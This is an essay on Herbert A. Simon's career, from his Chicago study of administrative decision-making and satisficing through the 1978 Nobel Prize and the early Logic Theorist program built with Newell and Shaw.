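# Herbert A. Simon: from Chicago political science to artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon

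## Chicago and Administrative Behavior, 1933–1949

Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001) was an American political scientist who became one of the founders of artificial intelligence and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. He first studied how city officials make decisions and concluded that they reason with far less knowledge and computing power than economic theory assumed. Augier and March (2001), in *Remembering Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, call him "first of all, a political scientist" and trace the idea behind much of his later work on thinking machines to those early years.

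### From Milwaukee to the Cowles seminars

Simon grew up in Milwaukee and entered the University of Chicago in 1933, planning to become a mathematical social scientist. In *Herbert Simon Biographical*, the sketch he wrote when he won the Nobel, he recalls thinking that the social sciences needed the rigor and mathematics that had made the "hard" sciences so successful. Economics was the obvious department, but the degree required an accounting course, so he majored in political science.

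Simon gave up little by switching. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, writes that Charles Merriam, the head of political science, ran the department so loosely that students could skip classes or take them elsewhere as long as they passed the exams. Simon put together his own curriculum. He studied politics with Merriam and Harold Lasswell, mathematical biophysics with Nicholas Rashevsky, and logic with Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist. Logical positivists held that a claim about the world is meaningful only if observation can test it. Simon also took graduate physics, partly to learn firsthand what a hard science was like.

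Simon's most important mentor, by his own account, was Henry Schultz, a mathematical economist. Schultz died in 1938, about four years before Simon finished his thesis, so the reference works that list him as Simon's doctoral supervisor can't be right. The committee that approved the thesis consisted of Leonard D. White, C. Herman Pritchett, Clarence Ridley and the philosopher Charner Perry.

The subject of the thesis came from an undergraduate term paper. In 1934–35, for Jerome Kerwin's class, Simon went to study how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about what the playgrounds were for, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own power, yet they quarreled constantly over how to divide money between physical upkeep and supervision of the children's play. According to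 Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. Simon wanted to know why they didn't.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) answers that "intellectually, they couldn't". Nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use, and the two managers had incompatible ideas of what they were paying for. The public works manager saw a playground as a green oasis in a gray city, while the recreation manager saw it as a place where children could play together under adult guidance. Simon calls this general pattern subgoal identification. When people cannot connect an organization's real aim to any particular action, they judge their actions by some nearer aim that they can see, and which one they pick depends on their job and experience. Simon was sixty-two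 when he gave this account of his student fieldwork, and he may well have tidied it. But the puzzle is real, and most of his later work on organizations goes back to it.

The term paper led to a job. After graduating in 1936, Simon became an assistant to Ridley, who directed the International City Managers' Association, and the two wrote *Measuring Municipal Activities* (1938), a handbook on how to judge what a city's services accomplish. That work brought him an invitation to Berkeley, where he directed a research group at the University of California's Bureau of Public Administration from 1939 to 1942. The group's statistical studies used IBM's new plug-board machines, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, and in one of them the group tried to work out how large a caseload a welfare agency should give its professional staff. Simon took his doctoral exams by mail and wrote his thesis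 after hours.

He went back to Chicago in 1942 to defend his thesis. Perry was the sharpest critic on the committee, and Kerwin and another examiner, Herman Finer, also had trouble with what Simon later called his stubborn positivism. Sources date the degree to 1942 or 1943. In 1942 he also took a post in political science at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. From about 1945 he regularly attended the seminars of the Cowles Commission, a research group then at the University of Chicago that was remaking economics as a mathematical subject. Jacob Marschak and Tjalling Koopmans were on its staff, Kenneth Arrow was among its students, and Milton Friedman often came. Simon called the seminars "a second education in economics". Marschak soon had him working on the likely economic effects of atomic energy. While attending these seminars, where economists were giving rational choice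 an exact mathematical form, Simon was turning his thesis into a book about the limits of rational choice.

### "The Proverbs of Administration"

Before the book came an attack on the textbooks of his own field. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, starts from the fact that proverbs tend to come in contradictory pairs: look before you leap, but he who hesitates is lost. That makes them handy for defending a decision after the fact and useless as science, because a scientific theory has to rule something out. He thought the accepted principles of administration had the same defect, and he examined four of them. Each is a recipe for greater efficiency:

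1. Specialize: divide the task among the members of the group.
2. Keep unity of command: arrange people in a definite hierarchy, so that nobody takes orders from two bosses.
3. Keep the span of control narrow: let only a few people, six perhaps, report directly to any one manager.
4. Group workers by purpose, by process, by clientele or by place.

A city can give each nurse a district and have her do all the nursing in it, or it can assign some nurses to school examinations and others to tuberculosis. Both plans specialize, so the principle of specialization gives no basis for choosing between them. The principle of unity of command is clear, but it conflicts with specialization. If an accountant in a school department answers only to an educator, the city's finance department can't give the accountant orders about accounting.

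Simon illustrates the span of control with two opposing proposals for reorganizing a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report directly to the health officer, who is swamped and has to attend personally to details such as treatments at the venereal disease clinic. To free the health officer to plan, the proposal adds a middle layer in which a medical officer takes over the clinics and child hygiene, one inspector becomes chief inspector and one nurse becomes head nurse. In the second, the existing middle layer is the problem, because the four best-trained of the twelve employees spend most of their time supervising, approvals come late, and too many matters are reviewed twice. This proposal abolishes the posts of chief inspector and head nurse, returns both people to inspecting and nursing, and has the health officer's secretary draw up the work schedules. Nine people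 will then report to the health officer, but according to the proposal this will hardly matter, since little besides schedules and policy needs coordinating.

Each proposal is sensible, but carrying out either one creates the problem that the other is meant to solve. When each manager has few subordinates, a question between two employees has to go up to their common superior, perhaps several levels above, and come back down as an order. Giving each manager more subordinates shortens this route but weakens the manager's control. Advocates of a narrow span had suggested three, five or eleven as the right number of subordinates, and Simon complained that none of them had explained how they got it.

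The fourth principle fails in a similar way. A city-county health unit can argue that it should run health care in the schools because health is its purpose, while the school board can argue for control because schoolchildren are its clientele. Simon adds that purpose and process differ only in degree. A typist moves her fingers to type, types to produce a letter, and produces the letter to answer an inquiry, so writing the letter is both the purpose of the typing and the process by which the office replies.

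Simon wrote that "almost everything can be salvaged" from the principles if administrators treat them as considerations to weigh and not as laws. Closet space matters in a house, but nobody should design a house around it. The field had no way to set the weights. To do so, it needed experiments on organizations whose aims were concrete enough to measure, with other influences held steady. He found almost none in public administration, apart from a handful of studies of social workers' caseloads, including the one from Berkeley.

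Simon's chief target was Luther Gulick, whose "Notes on the Theory of Organization" (1937) was a standard statement of the principles. Gulick's later defenders think Simon attacked a straw man. Hammond argued this in 1990, and Georgiou argued it again, principle by principle, in *A Blast at the Past* (2013). On specialization, Simon asks whether any increase in it raises efficiency, but then compares two nursing plans that are equally specialized, so his example doesn't answer his question. On unity of command, Gulick was writing about the workman who receives orders, while Simon writes about all the advice that influences an official's decision before any order is given. Gulick had himself complained that nobody had studied the span of control scientifically, and he had explained how it varies with the kind of work and the size and spread of the organization. On grouping, he listed fourteen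 advantages and sixteen disadvantages and concluded that there was apparently no one best system.

Most of this is fair to Gulick, and he should no longer be seen as someone who handed out maxims without thinking. But it does less damage to Simon's argument. Simon had granted in 1946 that Gulick and others were weighing pros and cons and asking when each principle applied. He complained that they had neither data nor a theory for setting one advantage against another, and a health officer can't decide whether to appoint a head nurse from a list of thirty pros and cons. Georgiou concedes one such gap: Gulick gives no guidance when top-down planning, which favors a narrow span of control, conflicts with bottom-up planning, which favors keeping similar work together.

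Georgiou's stronger criticism is of Simon's remedy. Simon wanted analysts to identify all the relevant criteria and apply all of them to every situation, an odd demand in a paper that goes on to discuss the limits of human reason.

### The argument of *Administrative Behavior*

A version of the 1946 paper became the second chapter of *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the book Simon made from his thesis. He had sent a draft of the book to about 200 people in 1945, and one of them, the telephone executive Chester Barnard, returned pages of detailed comments that led Simon to revise it thoroughly. Barnard also wrote the foreword. Simon freely acknowledged that he took several of the book's ideas, including its account of authority, from Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive* (1938).

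Simon treats a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises. Some premises are factual claims about the world, which evidence could show to be false. Others are value judgments about what someone ought to aim at, which no evidence can settle. When a fireman fights a house fire, for example, one value premise is that the city wants to keep its losses from fire low, and one factual premise is that a two-inch hose will put out this fire and an extinguisher won't. The fireman works out neither premise himself, because his officers choose the equipment and tell him what to use.

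On this view, two rational people with the same skills, values and knowledge will reach the same decision. So a manager who wants an organization to make better decisions should worry less about how well people reason and more about where their premises come from.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon set out what the classical model of rational choice requires. The chooser must know every available alternative and know, or be able to compute, all the consequences of each. He must also be certain how he will value those consequences, now and later, and have one consistent scale for comparing even very different ones. The Milwaukee managers couldn't meet that last requirement for a playground budget. Real people know a few of the alternatives and some of the consequences, and they guess at how they will feel about them. Bounded rationality is choice by people who mean to be rational but have limited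 knowledge, time and computing power.

On Simon's account organizations exist largely to cope with this, and they do it by handing people premises. He describes several channels:

- **Authority.** A subordinate accepts authority when he lets someone else's decision guide what he does, whatever he thinks of its merits. He will do this only within a certain range, which Simon, adapting Barnard, called the zone of acceptance. Within it, one expert's knowledge can steer many people who lack it.
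- **Loyalty.** Following Lasswell, Simon held that a person identifies with a group when he judges alternatives by their consequences for that group. This supplies values and cuts down the number of consequences he has to think about.
- **Training.** Training puts the premises in someone's head beforehand, so that headquarters can leave the decision to the person on the spot.
- **Communication.** Facts have to reach whoever decides, and decisions have to reach whoever acts. Simon thought that administrative theory knew very little about which kinds of knowledge travel easily.

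Of these, loyalty is the most likely to go wrong, since people often attach it to their own bureau rather than to the whole organization. Schwarz, Christensen and Zhu (2022), in *Bounded Rationality, Satisficing, Artificial Intelligence, and Decision-Making in Public Organizations*, note Simon's warning that such attachments can work against the larger organization and may force it to centralize decisions. But Simon also insisted that the limits of rationality can change. If loyalty to a small group is doing harm, a program that makes people aware of it may weaken it. Heukelom (2006), in *What Simon Says*, sees the central theme of all Simon's research as how people organize themselves to be more rational than any of them could be alone.

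### Efficiency, democracy and conflict

Simon measured good administration by efficiency, meaning the most accomplishment for a given expenditure. Dwight Waldo, a leading scholar of public administration, objected in a 1952 *American Political Science Review* article on democracy inside government agencies. He described the older doctrine as holding that "autocracy during hours is the price of democracy after hours", and he thought the field was at last moving away from it. He saw *Administrative Behavior* as a closely reasoned defense of efficiency just as others were giving efficiency up, and he also criticized the book's separation of facts from values.

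Simon's reply was mostly about rigor. He said Waldo did not understand positivism or the distinction he was attacking, and that the looseness political theorists tolerated "would not receive a passing grade in the elementary course in logic". Spender thinks this quarrel did more than the book to shape Simon's reputation in public administration.

Simon gives a better answer in the book. Efficiency doesn't determine aims, and in government, he wrote, final responsibility for them rests with the legislature. On this view, value premises come from the democratic process and administrators work out the means. That works only if value premises and factual premises stay separate in practice, and Simon's own first case suggests that they don't. No legislature had told the Milwaukee managers whether a playground was for green space or for supervised games. Each department had decided for itself,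 and their budget dispute was about values, although it appeared to be about costs. Frank Knight, the dominant figure in Chicago economics, had written in 1939 that nobody could consistently separate facts sharply from values. His article appeared in the journal that Perry edited, and Spender suggests, admitting that this is speculation, that Perry pressed the same point at Simon's thesis defense.

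Auer (2021) renews the complaint in *Proverbs of administration at 75*. He argues that efficiency was already doubtful as the field's guiding aim in 1946, and that Simon, though he attacked the old doctrine, kept the part that most needed questioning. Auer also finds Simon's program out of step with the goals that professional associations now set for public service, and uninspiring to students who want to strengthen American democracy.

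Another objection is that Simon doubted individuals but trusted organizations. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, points to his handling of a case study on the design of a battleship, where he concluded that planning could draw on every kind of expert without interference from the lines of authority. The history of scientists and ministers in wartime Britain makes that hard to believe. *Administrative Behavior* expects members of an organization to orient themselves to its goals, which assumes the cooperation that needs explaining. *Making Choices Rational* makes a related complaint that Simon studied the limits of rational choice but never questioned the premise that decision-making is rational. Simon had part of an answer, though the 1947 text does little with it. He held that people stay in an organization only while what it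 offers them balances what they contribute, and in commentary for a later edition he said that power and politics follow naturally from that picture.

The 1947 edition of *Administrative Behavior* refers to the "limits" of rationality but doesn't use the terms "bounded rationality" or "satisficing", Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. "Satisficing" appeared in a 1956 paper and "bounded rationality" in a 1957 book, *Models of Man*. Reviewers sometimes credit the dissertation with both terms, an understandable mistake, since Simon used both ideas to introduce the second edition of *Administrative Behavior* in 1957 and left the original chapters unchanged.

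Edward Banfield, a political scientist at Chicago, reviewed that edition and said that the first had been about maximizing, that satisficing undermined it, and that the first was the better book. Simon answered that satisficing had been implicit in the first: "men satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". Banfield was right about the wording. The 1946 paper defines good administration as getting the most for the money and likens its "administrative man" to the economists' "economic man" on that basis. Simon could fairly say that this was the goal and that he had never claimed people reach it, but he had not yet explained how they choose when they fall short. He admitted in his Nobel lecture that in the 1947 book rationality was bounded simply "when it falls short of omniscience", and that the theory still needed a positive account of how such people decide. He began working on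 one after moving to Pittsburgh in 1949.

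## Carnegie Tech, the models of limited rationality and the 1978 Nobel Prize

Simon left Chicago in 1949 to help build a new kind of business school. The Carnegie Institute of Technology (Carnegie Tech) in Pittsburgh had just received an endowment for a Graduate School of Industrial Administration, and Simon set it up with G. L. Bach, William Cooper and others. They wanted to base business education on economics and behavioral science. Simon thought their timing was lucky, because new mathematical methods for management and the electronic computer were just appearing.

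With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, Simon worked out rules for how much a factory should produce and how many people it should employ as sales vary. The rules are optimal if every cost follows a quadratic curve, so his doubts about optimization didn't come from an inability to do it.

He still mainly studied how people in organizations make decisions. He and his colleagues went into companies to watch people decide, and in 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn published a small study of how executives read the same business-school case. The sales and accounting executives thought the company in the case had a sales problem, while the manufacturing executives thought the problem was its internal organization. Their disagreement resembled the earlier quarrel over Milwaukee's playgrounds.

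### Selling a house

*Administrative Behavior* had explained what people can't do when they choose, and in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) Simon tried to describe what they do instead. The ideas came out of discussions in the summer of 1952, and he wrote the first draft as a consultant to RAND, a research corporation in Santa Monica, California.

Economists had several rules for rational choice. One was to pick the option with the highest expected value, and another was to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Simon saw no evidence that people follow such rules, or could follow them, when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed a procedure that asks much less of them:

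1. The person considers only some of the options that are open.
2. The person scores each outcome as satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). The aspiration level is the line between the two.
3. The person examines the options one at a time and takes the first one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.
4. Over a series of choices, the aspiration level moves. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

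In Simon's example, a person selling a house has decided that $15,000 is an acceptable price. An economist will object that this treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that the seller may never have to choose between two such offers. Offers often come one at a time, and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She then needs only to know the lowest price she will accept.

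The procedure can save a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where the next sixteen moves can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. He looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position. He noted that this works only if a player can recognize a good share of the winning positions as winning.

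Setting minimum standards also helps when a person wants several things that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs can set a minimum for salary, another for climate and another for prestige, and take a job that meets all three, without deciding how much sunshine is worth a thousand dollars. The managers in Milwaukee could have split their budget by setting one minimum standard for upkeep and another for supervision.

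When no option is good enough, a person can lower the aspiration level or look for other options. Simon calls people more persistent the more they rely on looking further. He had given students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to stick to the choices he gave them and kept trying to invent safer ones.

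In an appendix, Simon works out the best way for the seller to set her price. On any day, she should accept no less than she can expect to get by waiting. To illustrate his algebra with simple numbers, suppose that she has three days, that one offer arrives each day, and that $12,000, $15,000 and $18,000 are equally likely. On the last day she must take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower than that. A house still unsold on the second morning will then bring her $16,000 on average, so on the first day she should hold out for at least that much.

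She can do this calculation only if she knows the odds of every offer on every remaining day. Simon suggests that a seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. He calls this "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and thinks people can manage it in many practical situations.

The appendix matters because many economists came to see satisficing as optimization with the cost of searching included. George Stigler made that case in 1961 with the example of buying a used car. The buyer should keep visiting dealers until another visit would cost as much as it is likely to save. In his Nobel lecture, Simon pointed out that he had found the same equivalence in the house problem years earlier. He also allowed that in the long run, shifting aspiration levels might lead people to the optimal choice. But Stigler's buyer has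 to estimate the costs and returns of searching, on top of making a decision that was already too hard.

The 1955 model is imprecise in places. Simon called his rule for adjusting the aspiration level "a vague principle", and he based the whole procedure on everyday observation and psychologists' findings about aspirations. He also admitted that when a chess player has two ways to force mate, the model can't predict which one the player will choose, because nobody had a theory of the order in which people examine their options.

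### An animal looking for food

The 1955 paper was about the limits of the chooser. In its sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), Simon asked how much the surroundings can make up for those limits. He imagined an animal that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few of the junctions. The animal wanders at random until it sees food, then goes to it and eats. If it has energy to spare, it rests.

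Four numbers determine whether the animal survives. Two describe the maze: *p*, the share of points that hold food, and *d*, the number of paths leading on from each point. The other two describe the animal: *v*, the number of moves ahead it can see, and *H*, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Once the animal sees food, it needs up to *v* moves to reach it, which leaves *H* − *v* moves for searching.

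Let food lie at 1 point in 10,000, with 10 paths from each point, 3 moves of vision and 100 moves for searching. Each move brings 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 new points into view. The chance that none of them holds food is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 0.905, so the animal has a 9.5 percent chance of spotting a meal on any given move. It starves only if it fails 100 times running:

(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*d*^*v*) = (1 − 0.0001)^(100 × 1,000) ≈ 0.000045

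That is about 1 chance in 22,000 for each meal. An animal that could see only the point it stood on would find food within 100 moves 1 percent of the time.

With 133 moves for searching instead of 100, the chance of starving falls to about 1 in 600,000. With one more move of vision, it practically disappears. If food is half as common, the chance rises to about 1 in 150. The animal has no memory or plan, and it never compares one meal with another. It does well because the maze has so many paths that even short sight covers a lot of ground, and it would soon starve if it followed the same rule in a poorer maze.

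The biologist Nigel Franks, in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, suggests that this model makes Simon one of the first behavioral ecologists, who study how animals make choices in their natural surroundings. Franks also cites a classification by the social scientist Fred Emery, in which Simon's maze is the simplest of four kinds of environment. Its food is scattered at random, so there is nothing to learn, and no other animal competes for it. Other biologists have criticized the model most strongly for leaving out competition. If a rival eats half the food, an animal that was doing well enough may no longer be, and over many generations more efficient animals should replace those that do just well enough. Franks accepts this but thinks Simon's main point still holds, because the environment sets many of the limits on how well any animal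 can choose.

Nonacs and Dill, who study foraging, go further and argue that biologists can define satisficing only in ways that are trivial or that make it a special case of optimal foraging, and that nobody can test its predictions. This is a fair worry about the 1955 model, because an observer who sets the aspiration level after seeing the choice can explain any choice. But if the observer measures the level beforehand, the model predicts that the chooser will stop at the first option that reaches that level, even when a better one comes next.

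### From animals to firms

Simon and James March, a political scientist at the school, applied these ideas to companies and government agencies in *Organizations* (1958). They compared searching a haystack for the sharpest needle with searching for one sharp enough to sew with, and thought that people and organizations nearly always do the latter. Once an organization finds a method that works, it turns it into a routine and starts searching again when the results are no longer good enough.

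Richard Cyert and March developed this into a theory of the firm in 1963. A firm that doesn't maximize profit carries some slack, which cushions it when conditions change. To predict how such a firm will respond, an economist therefore has to know how it makes decisions, not just what the situation requires. Simon thought this requirement was one reason many economists disliked such theories.

### The Nobel Prize and the argument with Friedman

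On October 16, 1978, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978) that Simon had won the economics prize "for his pioneering research into the decision-making process within economic organizations". The Academy credited him with replacing the all-knowing, profit-maximizing entrepreneur with cooperating decision-makers who know too little to find the best alternative and settle for a satisfactory one. It also described him as "most of all, an economist", a label that many economists would have disputed. The Academy granted that his theories were less elegant than classical theory and less suited to analyzing the economy as a whole.

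Simon took up that last point in his lecture on December 8. His main opponent was Milton Friedman, who had argued in a famous 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Friedman's example was the law of falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum but works well enough for many objects that fall through air. In the same way, economists could assume that businessmen maximize profits, as long as the theory predicted prices and output well enough.

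Simon answered that the law works in air only when air resistance hardly matters, that is, when the assumption is nearly true. Nobody would use it to predict how fast a weight sinks in molasses. He also rejected the idea that economists can test the assumption of maximization only through its effects on whole markets. That would be so if nobody could see individual decisions, he said, "but we do have microscopes". Researchers can watch people decide, even second by second. Simon added that economists "believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice".

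The experiments Simon cited were the strongest evidence against Friedman's position. Defenders of the classical theory claimed only that people behave as if they performed its calculations, not that they consciously perform them, but the experiments showed people behaving otherwise. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that people often give far too little weight to what they already know, and in other situations hardly react to new evidence. Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found equally large departures from the theory in decisions about whether to buy flood insurance.

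Simon then argued that market data don't favor maximization either. Many theories, including maximization, predict the best-known fact in economics, that people usually buy less of something when its price goes up. Gary Becker, a strong supporter of the classical theory, had shown in 1962 that even irrational shoppers will tend to buy less, because a higher price means their money doesn't go as far. In other cases, Simon thought the classical theory did worse than its rival. It requires a firm's unit costs to rise eventually as the firm grows, but in many industries the data show them staying flat or falling. It also requires special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed to explain why the heads of larger companies earn more. Simon explained this by assuming only a customary ratio between a manager's pay and the pay of the people one level down, since larger companies have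 more levels.

He acknowledged that it would take a much longer review to prove the general claim. And the shopping example supports Milton Friedman as much as Simon, because if both theories predict the same thing, an economist who cares only about markets may as well use the simpler one. Simon replied that the predictions sometimes differ. Albert Ando and Benjamin Friedman had studied the doctrine that changes in the money supply have no lasting effect on output and jobs. The doctrine generally holds in models where people's forecasts already fit the economy, but it may fail over any finite period when people are still learning about a changing economy. Simon wanted economists to check whether their policy advice would change if they assumed that people make decisions differently, and to be careful with the advice if it did.

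### Rational expectations

The strongest competitor to Simon's program came from his own school, and partly from his own work. In the production-planning research, when costs were quadratic, a manager who didn't know next month's sales could plan as if they would equal their expected value and ignore the rest of the probabilities. Simon saw this as a simplification that gave good enough answers in a more complicated world, while Muth saw it as a model of how people deal with uncertainty in general.

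In a 1961 article, Muth proposed that people's expectations are, on the whole, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If a correct model of the hog market predicts a certain price next year, farmers will on average expect that price. Muth thought that economists' models "do not assume enough" rationality, while others had been saying that they assumed too much. If he was right, economists did not need to study how farmers form their expectations.

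Simon objected that the rule maximizes profit only if costs are quadratic, and he proposed calling it "consistent expectations" instead. He also noticed that when its supporters tried to allow for changing information, they had to add assumptions about what people pay attention to, which brought back the psychology the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. In 1978 he said it was too early for a final verdict. Economists largely sided with Muth. Robert Lucas, who had taught at the Carnegie school, won the Nobel in 1995 for making rational expectations central to macroeconomics.

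Economists eventually returned to bounded rationality, but they changed it. Esther-Mirjam Sent, a historian of economics, traced this change in *Sargent versus Simon* (1997). Thomas Sargent, another leader of the rational expectations movement, took up bounded rationality around 1990 and built models in which people learn from data as econometricians do. In many of these models, people end up with rational expectations. On Sent's account, Sargent wanted to strengthen the theory that Simon wanted to replace, and economists adopted Simon's idea but left out most of his psychology. Simon had made a similar complaint in his Nobel lecture about Stigler's search theory, which he said treated the limits on people's knowledge as one more cost in their environment and still assumed that they could calculate anything.

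That is still a common approach. In models of "rational inattention", which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, people have limited attention but divide it optimally. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), had observed that economists and cognitive psychologists both study rational behavior but seldom exchange ideas about it. As far as he knew, no American doctoral program in economics required students to master the psychological literature on rational choice.

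Some recent work stays closer to the original papers. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, connect the 1955 model with modern research on what observers can infer from people's choices. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns the model into an algorithm for managers and includes Simon's idea that people widen their search when good options are scarce. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) draws on the 1955 and 1956 papers to present a minimal model of how someone chooses while a target is still out of reach.

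According to *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018), the literature on bounded rationality has studied people's internal limits in great detail but mostly ignored the environment, which Simon considered just as important. The paper's example is sorting and filtering a list of options. A shopper who can sort a thousand flights by price doesn't have to compare them all to find the cheapest.

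## Newell, the Logic Theorist and the 1956 Dartmouth meeting

While Simon was working out how people make choices with a limited ability to calculate, he was also learning what computers could do. In 1952 he became a consultant to a RAND laboratory that was studying how air-defense crews make decisions. The laboratory had built a full-scale copy of an Air Force early warning station, where crews watched radar displays, phoned one another and decided whether to send up planes to investigate.

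There he met Allen Newell, who was 25. Newell had studied physics at Stanford and taken every course the mathematician George Polya taught there. Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945) was about heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but do not guarantee a solution. Simon (1997) recalls in *Allen Newell* that the two found common ground within minutes. Both thought that the way to understand decisions in an organization was to study how its members process information.

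### From radar maps to logic

The laboratory had no equipment that could show simulated planes moving across a radar screen, so Newell and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, used a punched-card calculator to work out each plane's position and print a series of maps. The machine was more primitive than the first true computers, but the marks it printed stood for airplanes, not numbers. A machine that could handle symbols for airplanes might also handle symbols for the premises of a decision.

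In the fall of 1954, Newell attended a talk at RAND by Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory, who described a working program that learned to recognize letters and other patterns. (Simon dates the talk to September; *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) puts it on a Friday in mid-November.) Newell called this his "conversion experience" and decided to spend his career simulating thought. He started with chess. His 1955 design borrowed from satisficing in that the program would stop searching once a move met its aspiration level, but he never got it running on the small computers of the time.

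Early in 1955 Newell moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon and take a doctorate in industrial management. RAND kept him on its payroll as a one-man Pittsburgh office. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with RAND's new computer, the JOHNNIAC, and the three worked together by phone and teletype. That fall they turned from chess to geometry, but people solve geometry problems with diagrams, and simulating how people see was too hard. They settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

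Shaw often gets too little credit. The first reports on the program carry only Newell's and Simon's names, though Shaw did much of the work of getting it to run on a computer. Newell later called him the genuine computer scientist of the three, and Simon describes the program as entirely joint work. The citation for the 1975 Turing Award, printed with Newell and Simon (1976), mentions Shaw as an early collaborator, but only Newell and Simon received the award.

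### How the Logic Theorist works

They called the program the Logic Theorist. It looks for proofs of the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". It starts with five axioms and the definition that "p implies q" means "not p or q".

A reader who checks a finished proof starts from the axioms and goes forward. The Logic Theorist starts from the theorem and works backward, looking for something already established that would yield it. It has three methods:

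1. Substitution: find an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its letters.
2. Detachment: to prove B, find a theorem of the form "A implies B" and make A the new problem.
3. Chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a theorem of the form "A implies B" and make "B implies C" the new problem, or start from the other end with "B implies C".

Substitution is enough for theorem 2.01, "(p implies not p) implies not p". In plain words, a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. The proof has three lines:

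- (A or A) implies A. This is an axiom.
- (not p or not p) implies not p. Here "not p" has replaced A.
- (p implies not p) implies not p. By the definition, "not p or not p" is the same as "p implies not p".

Proving theorem 2.55, "not p implies ((p or q) implies q)", requires detachment. In *Executable Archaeology*, Moews and Shrager (2026) print the proof that a 1963 version of the program finds. It uses theorem 2.53, "(A or B) implies (not A implies B)". Substituting p for A and "(p or q) implies q" for B makes the right-hand side of 2.53 the same as the goal. The program then has to prove only the left-hand side, "p or ((p or q) implies q)", which is theorem 2.25 and already on its list.

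A program could also derive everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until it reached the theorem. It would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem, but the number of derivations grows very rapidly as proofs get longer. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually type every book in the museum. The Logic Theorist isn't guaranteed to find a proof. It tries only steps that could lead to the goal and accepts the first proof it finds. The version published in 1956 stops taking up new subproblems after about 50 substitution attempts.

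In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed a systematic procedure for this kind of logic that didn't require trying everything. It proved all of the more than 200 such theorems in *Principia* in about three minutes of computing. The Logic Theorist was soon obsolete as a way to prove theorems, but its creators had wanted a program that solves problems the way people do, and people don't use Wang's procedure. Simon thought that looking for a proof was much like looking for a law that connects the planets' distances from the sun with the lengths of their years. In both cases someone searches selectively, without knowing beforehand which path will work.

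### Results, and two letters from Russell

On December 15, 1955, Simon worked through the program by hand and found that it could produce proofs. In January he told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the students, recalled, "And we all looked blank." One evening that month, Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students at the business school and gave each a card. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes his account, in which some people acted as subroutines and others as parts of the memory that held the axioms.

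The JOHNNIAC produced its first proof, of theorem 2.01, on August 9, 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon then gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order. For each one, they let it use all the earlier theorems, including any it had failed to prove. It proved 38. *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) reports that about half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

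Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory. But it could not have proved theorem 2.13, "p or not not not p", even with more of both. A person can start from "p or not p" and replace "not p" with "not not not p", which "not p" implies. None of the program's methods allowed a replacement inside an "or".

The version of the Logic Theorist that Newell and Simon published in 1956 had probably never run on a computer until Moews reconstructed it for the 2026 study. He had to correct misprints, supply missing instructions and fix a fault that made the program substitute forever. It then proved 40 of the 52 theorems. That is close to the original result, but it isn't an exact check because Moews had rewritten parts of the program. He also found that the published program could report that a proof existed but could not print it.

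The program found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85, which comes later in the chapter, than the one in *Principia*. The team wrote up the proof with "L. T." as first author. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the paper because a new proof of an elementary theorem wasn't notable.

In October 1956 Simon sent Russell a report on the program, and Russell replied on November 2 that he was delighted. He wished that he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand", according to Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010), a blog post that quotes a biography of Simon. In the same reply, Russell readily accepted that machines could handle all of deductive logic, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 3086* (2004), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's letters. Simon wrote again in September 1957 with news of the shorter proof, and Russell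 was delighted by "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me".

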